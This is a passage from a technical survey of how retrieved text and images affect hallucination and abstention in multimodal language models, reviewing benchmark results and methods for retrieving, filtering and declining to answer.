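The model started from a very low level, and even with its best search it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its truthfulness score of −3.8 is well below GPT-5 Mini's without any search. The experiment shows that better-aimed searches can reduce hallucination, but not that a strong model would gain as much.

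### The same model, a different result

The results for simple retrieval are much less favorable on another benchmark for smart glasses. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERGLASSES*, took 2,422 photographs with three brands of glasses and recorded which searches people needed to answer each question. They then gave two small models the results of a fixed search for every question.

| Model | No search | Image search | Text search |
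|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.5% | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 19.5% | 16.4% |

Llama's accuracy did not recover when it used both searches, and it got 14.8% right. On CRAG-MM, image and web search had raised the same model's accuracy from 24.4% to 35.3%. The questions, stores and prompts all differ, so it is hard to say which caused the reversal, but whether retrieval helps evidently does not depend on the model alone.

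Part of the loss came from questions that needed no search, where text search reduced Qwen's accuracy from 45.6% to 20.6% and Llama's from 33.1% to 16.6%. Accuracy also fell on questions that needed a text search, from 24.2% to 18.5% for Qwen, so searching less often would not have prevented all of the loss. Jiang and colleagues report only accuracy here, and some of the lost correct answers may have become abstentions.

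### Worse than no retrieval

Every retrieval system tested on *CROSSMODALQA*, a benchmark from September 2026, got fewer questions fully right than the same model without retrieval. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 pictures. Its 1,863 questions are in text only, but answering them requires facts from both articles and pictures. One example used to guide the question writing asks for the color of the cap in a Renaissance portrait held by the National Gallery in London. A system has to work out which portrait is meant and then look at it. Across the questions, the longest chain of steps leading to an answer averages 3.5 steps.

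GPT-4o wrote the answers in every row of the table. Exact match is the share of answers that contain every required fact and no unsupported one. F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × right facts ÷ (2 × right facts + unsupported facts + missing facts)

An answer with two correct facts, two unsupported ones and none missing fails exact match but has an F1 of 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The benchmark's overall F1 is calculated from the total fact counts across all questions.

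| What GPT-4o received | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Articles and pictures found by M²RAG | 14.2% | 27.5% |
| Results from mKG-RAG, searching pictures | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Results from mKG-RAG, searching text | 19.2% | 22.1% |
| All the correct articles and pictures | 66.1% | 70.3% |

The last row shows that GPT-4o could use the right material well, but the searches seldom supplied all of it. M²RAG's first five results included at least one relevant item for 71% of the questions, but on average they contained only 32% of the items needed. About four in five of its results were irrelevant.

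Finding only part of the evidence may not help much with such questions. In the portrait example, a search might find the relevant article on the National Gallery but return pictures of four other portraits. GPT-4o might then report the color of the wrong cap.

The scores fell below those of GPT-4o without retrieval, which missing evidence alone cannot explain because the model still had all its stored knowledge. Something about the added material or how the systems presented it must have made the answers worse. Cai and colleagues blame irrelevant results that distract the model. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by removing those results.

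M²RAG nearly matched GPT-4o on F1, but how the two compare depends on the measure. On questions that lead from a described picture to a written fact, M²RAG had a higher F1 than GPT-4o (28.2% against 20.9%) but a lower exact match (11.7% against 20.2%). Its answers apparently contained more of the right facts, but also either included more unsupported ones or left something out. Since the benchmark does not count abstentions separately, neither measure is a hallucination rate.

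The comparison is also somewhat unfair to mKG-RAG, which had raised accuracy on Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek. Its developers designed it to search with a photograph and a question together, and Cai and colleagues had to adapt it to questions without photographs. GPT-4o also had an advantage when answering without retrieval, because Wikipedia is probably in its training data and an answer such as a color is fairly easy to guess. Without retrieval, it did best on questions that end with a detail in a picture, getting 37.2% of the longer ones right.

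## Why do models follow retrieved material that is wrong or beside the point?

Distracting search results may explain why retrieval lowered GPT-4o's scores on CROSSMODALQA, but a search can distract a model in several ways. Suppose that someone photographs Mukden Palace and asks when it was built. The search might return four kinds of bad context:

- **Irrelevant:** an article on tiltrotor aircraft.
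- **Related but insufficient:** an article on Mukden Palace that gives its location but no date.
- **About a lookalike:** an accurate article on the Forbidden City, with its date.
- **False:** an article on Mukden Palace with the wrong date.

The article on the lookalike and the article with the false date are the most dangerous, because each gives the model a wrong answer it can copy. A model could reject the article on the Forbidden City by comparing it with the photograph, but it could reject the false date only if it already knew the right one or had another source.

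### Too little information

The clearest evidence on insufficient material comes from text-only models. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. The answer need not be true, so the article with the false date would count. A checker that read only the question "When was this palace built?" and the article on the Forbidden City would probably call that article sufficient too, because only the photograph reveals the mismatch.

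The researchers labeled 115 difficult questions by hand and tested five models on them. The context was sufficient for 54.8% of the questions.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
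| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With insufficient context, every model declined to answer at least half of the questions. But when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were wrong more often than right. About four in five of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were wrong, compared with about one in seven when the context was sufficient.

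On larger benchmarks, the models were less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues report that when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts.

Insufficient context can still be useful. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered 48.0% of all questions correctly with no context. With retrieval, it answered 59.5% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, and 71.9% of those with sufficient context. These groups contain different questions, so some of the difference may reflect the questions' difficulty. But a passage can also supply one missing fact, and the model can fill in the rest from stored knowledge.

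Models also abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, so declining without current information was often sensible. Most FreshQA questions came with sufficient context, so part of the drop in abstentions was desirable.

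A model that declines fewer questions does not necessarily give more wrong answers. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, a small Mistral model declined 29.8% of questions without retrieval and 11.8% with it. Its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% because its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

### Answering only from the passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports the opposite failure in a text-only experiment. Fasolino ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous things. For each question, the system retrieved three passages and instructed the model to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". For comparison, Fasolino gave the model either three true but irrelevant passages with the same instruction, or no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge.

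Each condition had 147 runs. The last two columns assume that every answer was wrong if it was neither right nor an abstention.

| What the model received | Right | Declined | Wrong | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% | 67 |
| Retrieved passages, unedited | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 67 |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

When given irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It was also about six percentage points less accurate with the passages retrieved by the search than with no passages. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but declined to answer with the retrieved ones. Those passages did not contain the answer, and the model had been instructed not to answer from memory.

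The truthfulness score is the same with and without the retrieved passages because retrieval reduced the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers by about the same amount.

Which failure appears depends largely on the instruction. A model told to answer only from the passages will decline when they don't contain the answer, even if it knows the answer. A model that may also use stored knowledge can recover from a bad search, but it can also guess. However, Fasolino notes that the comparison with no passages is not strictly matched, because that condition needed a different instruction. He also did not test irrelevant passages with an instruction that allowed stored knowledge. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same passages under both instructions.

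The strict instruction may also work better for unfamiliar subjects than for these famous ones, because when a model has no information about a subject, such as a rare moth, declining to answer doesn't replace a correct answer.

Fasolino tested false passages by editing the retrieved text, for instance by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with unedited text, it failed on 35.7% when one passage was false, 54.0% when two were, and 72.0% when all three were.

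Many of these failures were abstentions. With three false passages, the model declined to answer in 62.9% of all runs and repeated a false detail in 15.2%. It readily repeated a substituted place or number but almost never an inserted "not". More than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also said the information was insufficient, so a refusal does not prove the model had detected the falsehood. People can exploit the tendency to repeat false details by planting false documents in a knowledge base.

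### Text against picture

A multimodal model can check a passage against the picture, but many don't. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models questions they could answer from a picture. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write one short description that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. They also used irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, and warned the models that the added text might contain errors.

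They then looked at questions where a model gave different answers from the picture alone and from the text alone. When the model had both, they counted which answer it chose:

text preference = text answers ÷ (text answers + picture answers)

If a model's answers match the text 60 times, the picture 20 times and neither 20 times, its text preference is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The table shows results for questions about everyday photographs paired with false text.

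| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% |

The two large commercial models mostly answered from the picture, while smaller and open models were much easier to mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy despite its low text preference, probably because many of its answers matched neither the picture nor the text. The text preference measure excludes such answers.

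The kind of text mattered a great deal. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 92.3% with supporting text and 79.4% with irrelevant text, and the latter was almost the same as its score with no text. Deng and colleagues also used a keyword search to find passages that resembled the question but had no connection to the picture, which is the sort of text that search engines tend to return. Models followed these passages more often when the resemblance was closer, even though the passages could not help them.

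Simple instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the picture instead of the text lowered its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Multimodal models may follow wrong or irrelevant retrieved material partly because they learn from far more text than pictures. Deng and colleagues derive upper limits on a model's expected error after training on N text examples and M multimodal ones. Each limit includes a penalty for the mismatch between the two kinds of data, weighted by M ÷ (N + M) for text inputs and N ÷ (N + M) for multimodal inputs. If nine tenths of the examples are text, the penalty is nine times as large for multimodal inputs as for text. This is compatible with a bias towards text, but a limit on error does not determine which of two conflicting sources a model will follow.

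An experiment with further training gives more direct evidence that models can learn to weigh the sources differently. Researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with supporting text and others with false, irrelevant or no added text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, but its accuracy with supporting text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so the model also became somewhat less likely to use text that would help it.

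### How irrelevant text moves an answer

Irrelevant text contains nothing about the picture, yet it can still change what a model reports seeing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured this with yes-or-no questions such as whether a certain object is in the picture. They asked each question with and without a random passage from Wikipedia and compared the model's margin between the two answers:

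m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means that the model prefers yes. The researchers found that the margin with the passage, m_c, was close to a simple function of the margin without it, m₀:

m_c ≈ a × m₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is present in an image, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. Suppose the model starts with a margin of 1.5 in favor of yes, which is a probability of about 82% if yes and no are the only options. The passage changes the margin to 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225, so the probability of yes falls to about 44% and the model answers no. A starting margin of 4 would fall to 1.15, and the model would still answer yes.

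A yes becomes a no if its margin is smaller than −b ÷ a, or about 1.9. Few answers on POPE fell into this range, and only 2.3% of LLaVA's answers changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Total attention is fixed, so if the passage receives 45% of it, only 55% of the model's original preference remains, and the passage adds its own influence. This account is rough, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not establish the cause.

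The effect became much larger when an added line introduced the passage as possibly related to the picture. On MME, a broader benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers without that line and 42.0% with it. The line made almost no difference for InternVL3, which changed 7.8% of its answers without it and 7.9% with it. A typical retrieval prompt also presents its results as relevant, so it may make bad results more persuasive.

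Most of the changed answers went from yes to no. On questions about objects, the models therefore more often denied that something was in the picture when it was, which is an error but doesn't invent an object. In a preliminary test with open descriptions, irrelevant text made the answers shorter and more focused on the most prominent objects.

The researchers also fitted the formula to tests with retrieved text. It described the shift well, but a and b differed from their values in the controlled tests, so the values for LLaVA on POPE cannot be used to predict errors in a working retrieval system.

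### The same passage as text and as an image

A retrieved page may reach a model as text or as a screenshot. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether 13 multimodal models treat the two alike. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way five times from memory. They then gave the model a passage that contradicted its answer, either as text or as an image of the same words, and measured how often it adopted the passage's answer.

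gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) ÷ (image rate + text rate)

If a model adopts the passage's answer 50% of the time from an image and 20% of the time from text, the gap is the difference as a percentage of the sum (100 × 30 ÷ 70), or about 43. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this gap on one of the two datasets and a gap of 23 on the other. GPT-5.4 also adopted the answer more often from images, with gaps of 15 and 4. Most open models showed small gaps, though some older LLaVA models adopted the answer more often from text.

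Lee and colleagues say these results contradict the idea that models trust text blindly. But the two studies are hard to compare, because Deng and colleagues tested text that conflicted with a photograph, while Lee and colleagues used images of written passages, not photographs. A model could well trust a screenshot of an encyclopedia entry and still ignore what a photograph of a bird shows.

When a text and an image supported different wrong answers, their order often determined which one the model followed. On one dataset, OmniVinci strongly favored the text when the image came first (a gap of −65) and the image when the text came first (+87). Changing the order reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on that dataset and six on the other, mostly towards whichever source came last. But in the earlier study, Phi3.5 relied more on text when the text came first, so there seems to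 be no general rule about order.

The way software prepares an image can change which source a model follows. When Lee and colleagues cut up images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, the model's gap went from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's.

### When stored knowledge wins

Models do not always follow outside evidence. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded models' unaided answers about a picture, then added another picture of the same thing with a false description, such as one that called the Sydney Opera House the White House. On average, all four main models they compared kept their original answer more often than they adopted the false one, but how often they did so depended heavily on what the description got wrong.

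| Model | Followed a false name | Followed a false date about a person | Followed a false occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15% | 96% | 5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 41% | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 64% | 11% |

On multiple-choice questions, the models mostly resisted a false name or occupation but accepted a false birth year. Jia and colleagues think that models trained mainly on visual tasks are more secure in recognition than in factual knowledge. That does not explain why the models resisted false occupations, since an occupation is also a fact. A simpler possibility is that a birth year is arbitrary and hard to memorize, whereas much of what a model has learned about Elon Musk fits with his being a businessman.

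The measure counts an original answer as kept whether or not it was right. The benchmark also uses prominent people, buildings and brands, which models recognize best. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models kept their original answers more often. Keeping the original answer protects a model from false material, but it would also prevent accurate material from correcting a mistaken identification.

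A model's stored knowledge can also override the picture, even without retrieval. For *Insight Over Sight*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated 374 images of unlikely scenes, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen, and asked nine models about them. In about 20% of answers, the models reported what common sense suggested instead of what the picture showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 43.6% of the yes-or-no questions. Similar associations can lead a vision-audio model to report a siren because it sees a police car.

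Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on stored knowledge, while telling them to prioritize the picture helped markedly. A similar instruction had only a weak effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, so this remedy doesn't work for every kind of conflict.

A model's stored answer can itself be unclear. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the same multiple-choice questions with a picture of an entity and with its name. On ViQuAE, LLaVA-7B's answers to the two versions differed for 41.7% of the questions about entities it had recognized. Its accuracy was 20.3 points lower with pictures, so the researchers subtracted that gap and attributed the differing answers on at least 21.4% of the questions to conflicting knowledge.

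The corresponding figure for the 34-billion-parameter version was 20.5%, hardly lower. A model that doesn't know a fact can also guess differently each time, so some of these conflicts may reflect missing knowledge. Either way, a retrieved passage may agree with the answer a model would give from a name and contradict the answer it would give from the picture.

### Another patient's report

The best count of right answers that retrieval made wrong comes from medical images. In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-Med, a medical multimodal model, on yes-or-no questions about X-rays and eye images. For each image, their system retrieved closely matching reports and gave them to the model. This is a case of lookalikes, because the reports belonged to other patients and a report that is accurate about one person's lungs may be wrong about another's.

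Between 47% and 59% of the errors with retrieval were on questions that the model had answered correctly without it. If the published accuracies cover the same questions, combining them with these percentages gives the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Dataset | Right without reports | Right with reports | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
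|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray (chest X-rays) | 75.5% | 77.2% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed (eye images) | 63.0% | 66.2% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 75.8% | 67.4% | 19.2% | 10.7% |

On IU-Xray, retrieval changed accuracy by less than two points but changed nearly a quarter of the answers. On MIMIC-CXR, it turned almost twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Xia and colleagues note that the reports in that collection are very long and tend to confuse the model.

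The study blames over-reliance on retrieved text when right answers become wrong after retrieval, but some of these answers may have changed by chance. Without any reports, the same model scored 82.5% on MIMIC-CXR when it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, compared with 75.8% originally. The lower score therefore seems to come from a less stable way of generating answers, and a second run without reports might also have turned some right answers wrong.

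To reduce over-reliance, the researchers collected cases where retrieved reports had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and trained the model to prefer the right one. With retrieval, its accuracy on MIMIC-CXR rose from 67.4% to 80.1%. Choosing the number of reports more carefully raised it to 83.9%, only 1.4 points above greedy decoding without reports. On the other two datasets, the full method beat greedy decoding by 9 to 11 points. The researchers did not test the same training without retrieval, so it is unclear how much the reports themselves contributed to these gains.

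*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a later paper on chest X-rays, concludes that retrieval is a separate source of findings that the image doesn't support, and that it adds more of them than the model invents on its own. The paper attributes this to adding reports to the prompt without giving the model a way to check them against the patient's image. The badly matched knowledge graph entries in the synthesizer example may have done harm for the same reason.

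### Are models easier to mislead when they are unsure?

Two of the studies tested something close to whether a model that knows little about a subject will accept almost anything it reads about it. Deng and colleagues sorted questions by how certain a model was when it had only the picture and when it had only the text. They measured certainty as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a certainty of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

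When only one source, the picture or the text, gave the models a confident answer, they tended to follow that source. When neither did, they often gave a third answer. Wang and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant text mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

But neither study sorted pictures by how rare their subjects were, and a model can give a wrong name with high confidence, as Gemini 3 Pro often did on WorldVQA. A model that confidently mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City may therefore disregard an accurate article on Mukden Palace and readily follow one on the Forbidden City.

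## When should a system retrieve, discard what it found or decline to answer?

A system asked about Mukden Palace may retrieve an article on the Forbidden City. It can answer from the article, discard it and answer from stored knowledge, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely each answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

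p − c × (1 − p)

This is better than abstaining when it is above zero, which happens when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The truthfulness score sets c at 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If c is 3, the threshold rises to 0.75.

The effect of retrieval on p, the probability of a correct answer, depends on whether the search found the right entry. Suppose a system answers correctly 85% of the time with the right entry and 10% of the time without it, and let c, the penalty for a wrong answer, be 1. If the search finds the right entry for half of the questions, overall accuracy is 0.475, and the system scores 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05 if it always answers. If it spotted every wrong entry and declined those questions, it would score 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35.

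Real filters make mistakes. The last column assumes one that discards 80% of the wrong entries but also 20% of the right ones.

| Right entry found | Always answer | Perfect filter | Imperfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 90% of the time | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

When the search succeeds nine times in ten, accuracy is 0.775 and always answering scores 0.55. The imperfect filter now does more harm than good, because most of what it discards is correct. Filtering is therefore most useful when the search is poor, as it often is for rare things.

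A system that discards a retrieved entry can still answer from stored knowledge if that answer meets the threshold, though answers about unfamiliar concepts usually won't.

A working system has to estimate these chances, but some methods do little more than make a model decline more often. Declining at random doesn't change the share of given answers that are wrong, so if that share falls, the method separates good answers from bad ones to some extent.

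### Three competition entries

The 2025 KDD Cup on CRAG-MM scored answers with c = 1. These three entries used Llama 3.2 11B as their main model.

Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, describe a system that checks each answer before giving it:

1. A small text model decides whether the question needs outside information and whether it concerns current events.
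2. The main model summarizes the photograph with the question in mind. The system then searches, scores the paragraphs it finds for relevance and keeps at most three.
3. The main model answers once with these paragraphs and once without them, and judges whether the two answers agree.
4. A further check compares the answer with the photograph and the paragraphs, breaks the question into parts, and produces a confidence between 0 and 1.
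5. The system gives the answer only if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or 1.0 if it has no useful paragraphs. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

The published percentages fit a test of 104 questions. On that basis, Llama with plain retrieval got 29 right and 65 wrong, and declined 10. The full system got 15 right and 3 wrong, and declined 86. The share of answered questions that were wrong fell from 69% to 17%. Choosing 18 of the plain-retrieval answers at random would have given about 6 right answers, so the checks did much more than make the system decline more often.

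It lost half of the right answers, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the reward for a right one. But 18 answers are too few to estimate the share of errors precisely.

The agreement rule also has a drawback for unfamiliar concepts. When retrieval corrects a wrong answer, the two versions disagree, so the system declines. It loses the corrections that are the main reason to retrieve, and mostly answers questions the model could already answer.

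Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model to decide for itself whether to answer. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, including refusals with explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

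When trained directly on this reward, the model learned to decline almost every question. The researchers prevented this with a curriculum that began with easy questions, which GPT-4.1 could answer, then used equal numbers of easy and hard ones, and ended with about two hard questions for every easy one.

| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
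| Original model | 19.7% | 8.5% | 71.8% | 78% | −52.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 26.2% | 23.7% | 50.1% | 66% | −23.8 |
| With reinforcement learning, no curriculum | 5.9% | 90.9% | 3.2% | 35% | 2.7 |
| With curriculum | 19.0% | 71.3% | 9.7% | 34% | 9.3 |
| With curriculum and web search | 28.2% | 58.7% | 13.1% | 32% | 15.1 |

The curriculum hardly changed the error share, but it tripled the number of right answers. The final system gave more right answers than the original model and less than a fifth as many wrong ones.

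Zhang and colleagues write that web search reduced hallucination, but wrong answers rose from 9.7% to 13.1% of all questions. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell slightly, because about three quarters of the additional answers were right. The researchers abandoned image search, which returned so much irrelevant material that it sometimes made the results worse, even when they cropped the photographs by hand. Their entry retrieved nothing on the task that allowed only image search, and it came first.

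The system became more cautious between the second and third training stages, the last two. Wrong answers fell by 17.1 points and right answers by 5.6. This raises the score under the competition's rules, and would lower it only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than a third of the reward for a right one.

*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes another entry that did not use retrieval. The team trained 65 simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal vectors whether its answer was right. The system gave an answer only if the classifiers' average score for the answer being correct exceeded 0.65. The researchers compared this filter with asking the model whether the picture contained the answer, and with requiring a minimum probability for the answer's tokens.

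| Filter | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 5.8% | 73.5% | 78% |
| Asking the model | 8.0% | 80.2% | 11.8% | 60% |
| Token probability | 6.4% | 85.3% | 8.4% | 57% |
| Internal vectors | 8.2% | 87.3% | 4.5% | 35% |

The filter on internal vectors kept as many right answers as asking the model did, with well under half the errors. The researchers chose the filter's settings on the same questions, but it did nearly as well on the private test, with 8.8% right and 5.2% wrong. Most evidence that models have internal signals of their own ignorance comes from text, and this result suggests that similar signals exist for questions about photographs. But the filter may partly detect hard types of question rather than unfamiliar things.

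The filter still discarded three fifths of the correct answers. None of the three studies separates common things from rare ones, although CRAG-MM contains both.

### Checking what the search returned

*mR²AG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains LLaVA-1.5-7B to decide, before answering, whether to search and whether a retrieved passage is useful. The model begins its output with a special token that means "retrieve" or "do not retrieve". If it retrieves, the system splits the five best Wikipedia articles into paragraphs, and the model marks each one relevant or irrelevant and writes a candidate answer for each relevant paragraph. The system then multiplies three scores, for the match with the article, the paragraph's relevance and the model's confidence in the answer, and returns the candidate with the highest product.

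The full method's accuracy on InfoSeek was 40.2%, compared with 30.7% for plain retrieval, but plain retrieval used only the summary of one article. When the model read five whole articles, accuracy was 37.2%, so judging separate paragraphs added 3 points. The full method needed about 39 model calls per question and took 3 seconds, while plain retrieval took 0.3 seconds.

The decision to search was over 99% accurate on InfoSeek, but the model had learned to recognize the type of question rather than gaps in its own knowledge. In training, every question from an ordinary visual dataset had the label "do not retrieve" and every question from the knowledge datasets had "retrieve". The model would therefore search for the date of the Eiffel Tower even if it had the date stored.

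The relevance check is similarly limited because its training paragraphs from the two visual benchmarks came from the right article. The model therefore learned which part of that article answers a question, but not how to reject an article about a lookalike. Retrieving 20 articles instead of five raised retrieval recall from 58.6% to 70.6%, but accuracy only from 40.2% to 40.4%.

The study scores accuracy without counting abstentions. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 39.8%, on entities that were absent from the training questions. But such entities can be famous, so this result doesn't show how well the system handles rare ones.

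In *MMAgent-R²*, the same lead researchers later moved the check from text to pictures (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a batch of candidate entries with photographs, compares them with the user's photograph, and either selects one or rejects the whole batch. After a rejection, the search supplies the next batch, up to a fixed limit. Training rewards the model for selecting the right entity and for rejecting a batch that does not contain it. The system beat the previous best result on Encyclopedic-VQA by 7.2 points.

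When the model rejects a batch of results, it searches again rather than declining to answer. The final answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so a model that has rejected every batch loses nothing by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers would be simple to add, but the competition results suggest that it could also teach the model to decline nearly everything.

### Practice with bad passages

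Another approach leaves bad results in the input and trains the model to ignore them. *RoRA-VLM* (2024) adds an entry about a random wrong entity to the retrieved entries and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024) uses harder distractors (irrelevant images that resemble relevant ones) and adds visual noise to images. The survey *Ask in Any Modality* (2025) lists several related methods.

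The choice of distractors in training probably matters a lot. A model that learns to ignore an article on tiltrotor aircraft when the photograph shows a palace may still not have learned to tell two palaces apart. Training a model to ignore distractors can also make it less responsive to good material, as Deng and colleagues found with LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

These methods do not teach a model to abstain either, because the training target is always an answer. If none of the retrieved entries contains that answer and the model has not stored it, the example may teach the model to guess, much as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can. This is an inference that researchers could test by making "I don't know" the target in those cases.

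### Searching only when necessary

A model that can answer correctly from memory gains little by searching, and a misleading result may lead it to a wrong answer. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B when to search. The model can answer without searching or search up to twice, using the photograph or a text query it writes. It receives a smaller reward for a right answer if it searched.

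Suppose a correct answer scores 1 from memory and 0.9 after a search. A model with a 50% chance of being right from memory and a 60% chance after searching has an expected score of 0.5 without a search and 0.54 with one, so it should search. If its chance from memory were 55%, it should answer without searching.

To build the training set, the researchers chose common concepts, such as cars and trees, and rare ones, such as astrolabes, from MetaCLIP's vocabulary. They added other questions, had a preliminary model try each question eight times, and recorded whether it ever answered correctly without searching. The final set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that did not.

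On five benchmarks, the trained model averaged 54.6% accuracy and used 67% of its permitted searches. The original model averaged 51.6% when it always made both searches. But the trained model also beat the original when both models had to search every time, so at least some of the gain came from better queries and better reading of the results. The improvement was 5.8 points on SimpleVQA, where the original model already knew the most, and only 0.4 points on LiveVQA, which consists of recent material. Searching selectively therefore mainly reduced the number of searches and did little for the least familiar subjects.

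Wu and colleagues do not break down their results by rarity. They also do not count abstentions, so the study cannot show whether the model became more cautious. Their reward gives abstentions no more credit than wrong answers.

Later systems choose the type of search according to what the model is missing. *Learning to Search* (2026) first tests whether the model can answer unaided. If it fails but recognizes the entity, the training example calls for a text search. If it can't identify the entity, the example calls for an image search. *ProMSA* (2026) makes a similar distinction and sets separate limits on the number of image and text searches. This approach is sensible when a model can detect that it hasn't recognized something, but a model that is confident in a wrong name would choose a text search when it needs an image search.

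*SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) gives an example of such a search going wrong. Starting from a generic picture about songwriting, the system looked for a member of the Songwriters Hall of Fame and settled on Taylor Swift, when the intended person was Ben Peters. Its evidence was consistent but concerned the wrong person, and more searching would not necessarily have exposed the mistake.

### Can a model reject what it cannot recognize?

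One objection to filtering retrieved entries is that filters may fail on the unfamiliar concepts that need them. A model that cannot recognize a rare moth may also be unable to tell that a retrieved entry describes a different moth.

The best evidence against the objection comes from *FieldGuideRAG* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on species they could rarely name. Its store holds one photograph of each species. An encoder picks the likely candidates, usually 10 to 20, and the model compares the user's photograph with each candidate's. Each candidate's score is the probability that the model gives to "yes, the same species".

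The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the second column, the model chose from a list of every species name in the store. The third column shows how often the encoder's closest match was right. The last column gives the chance that a photograph whose species is in the store gets a higher top score than one whose species is missing. Guessing would give 0.5.

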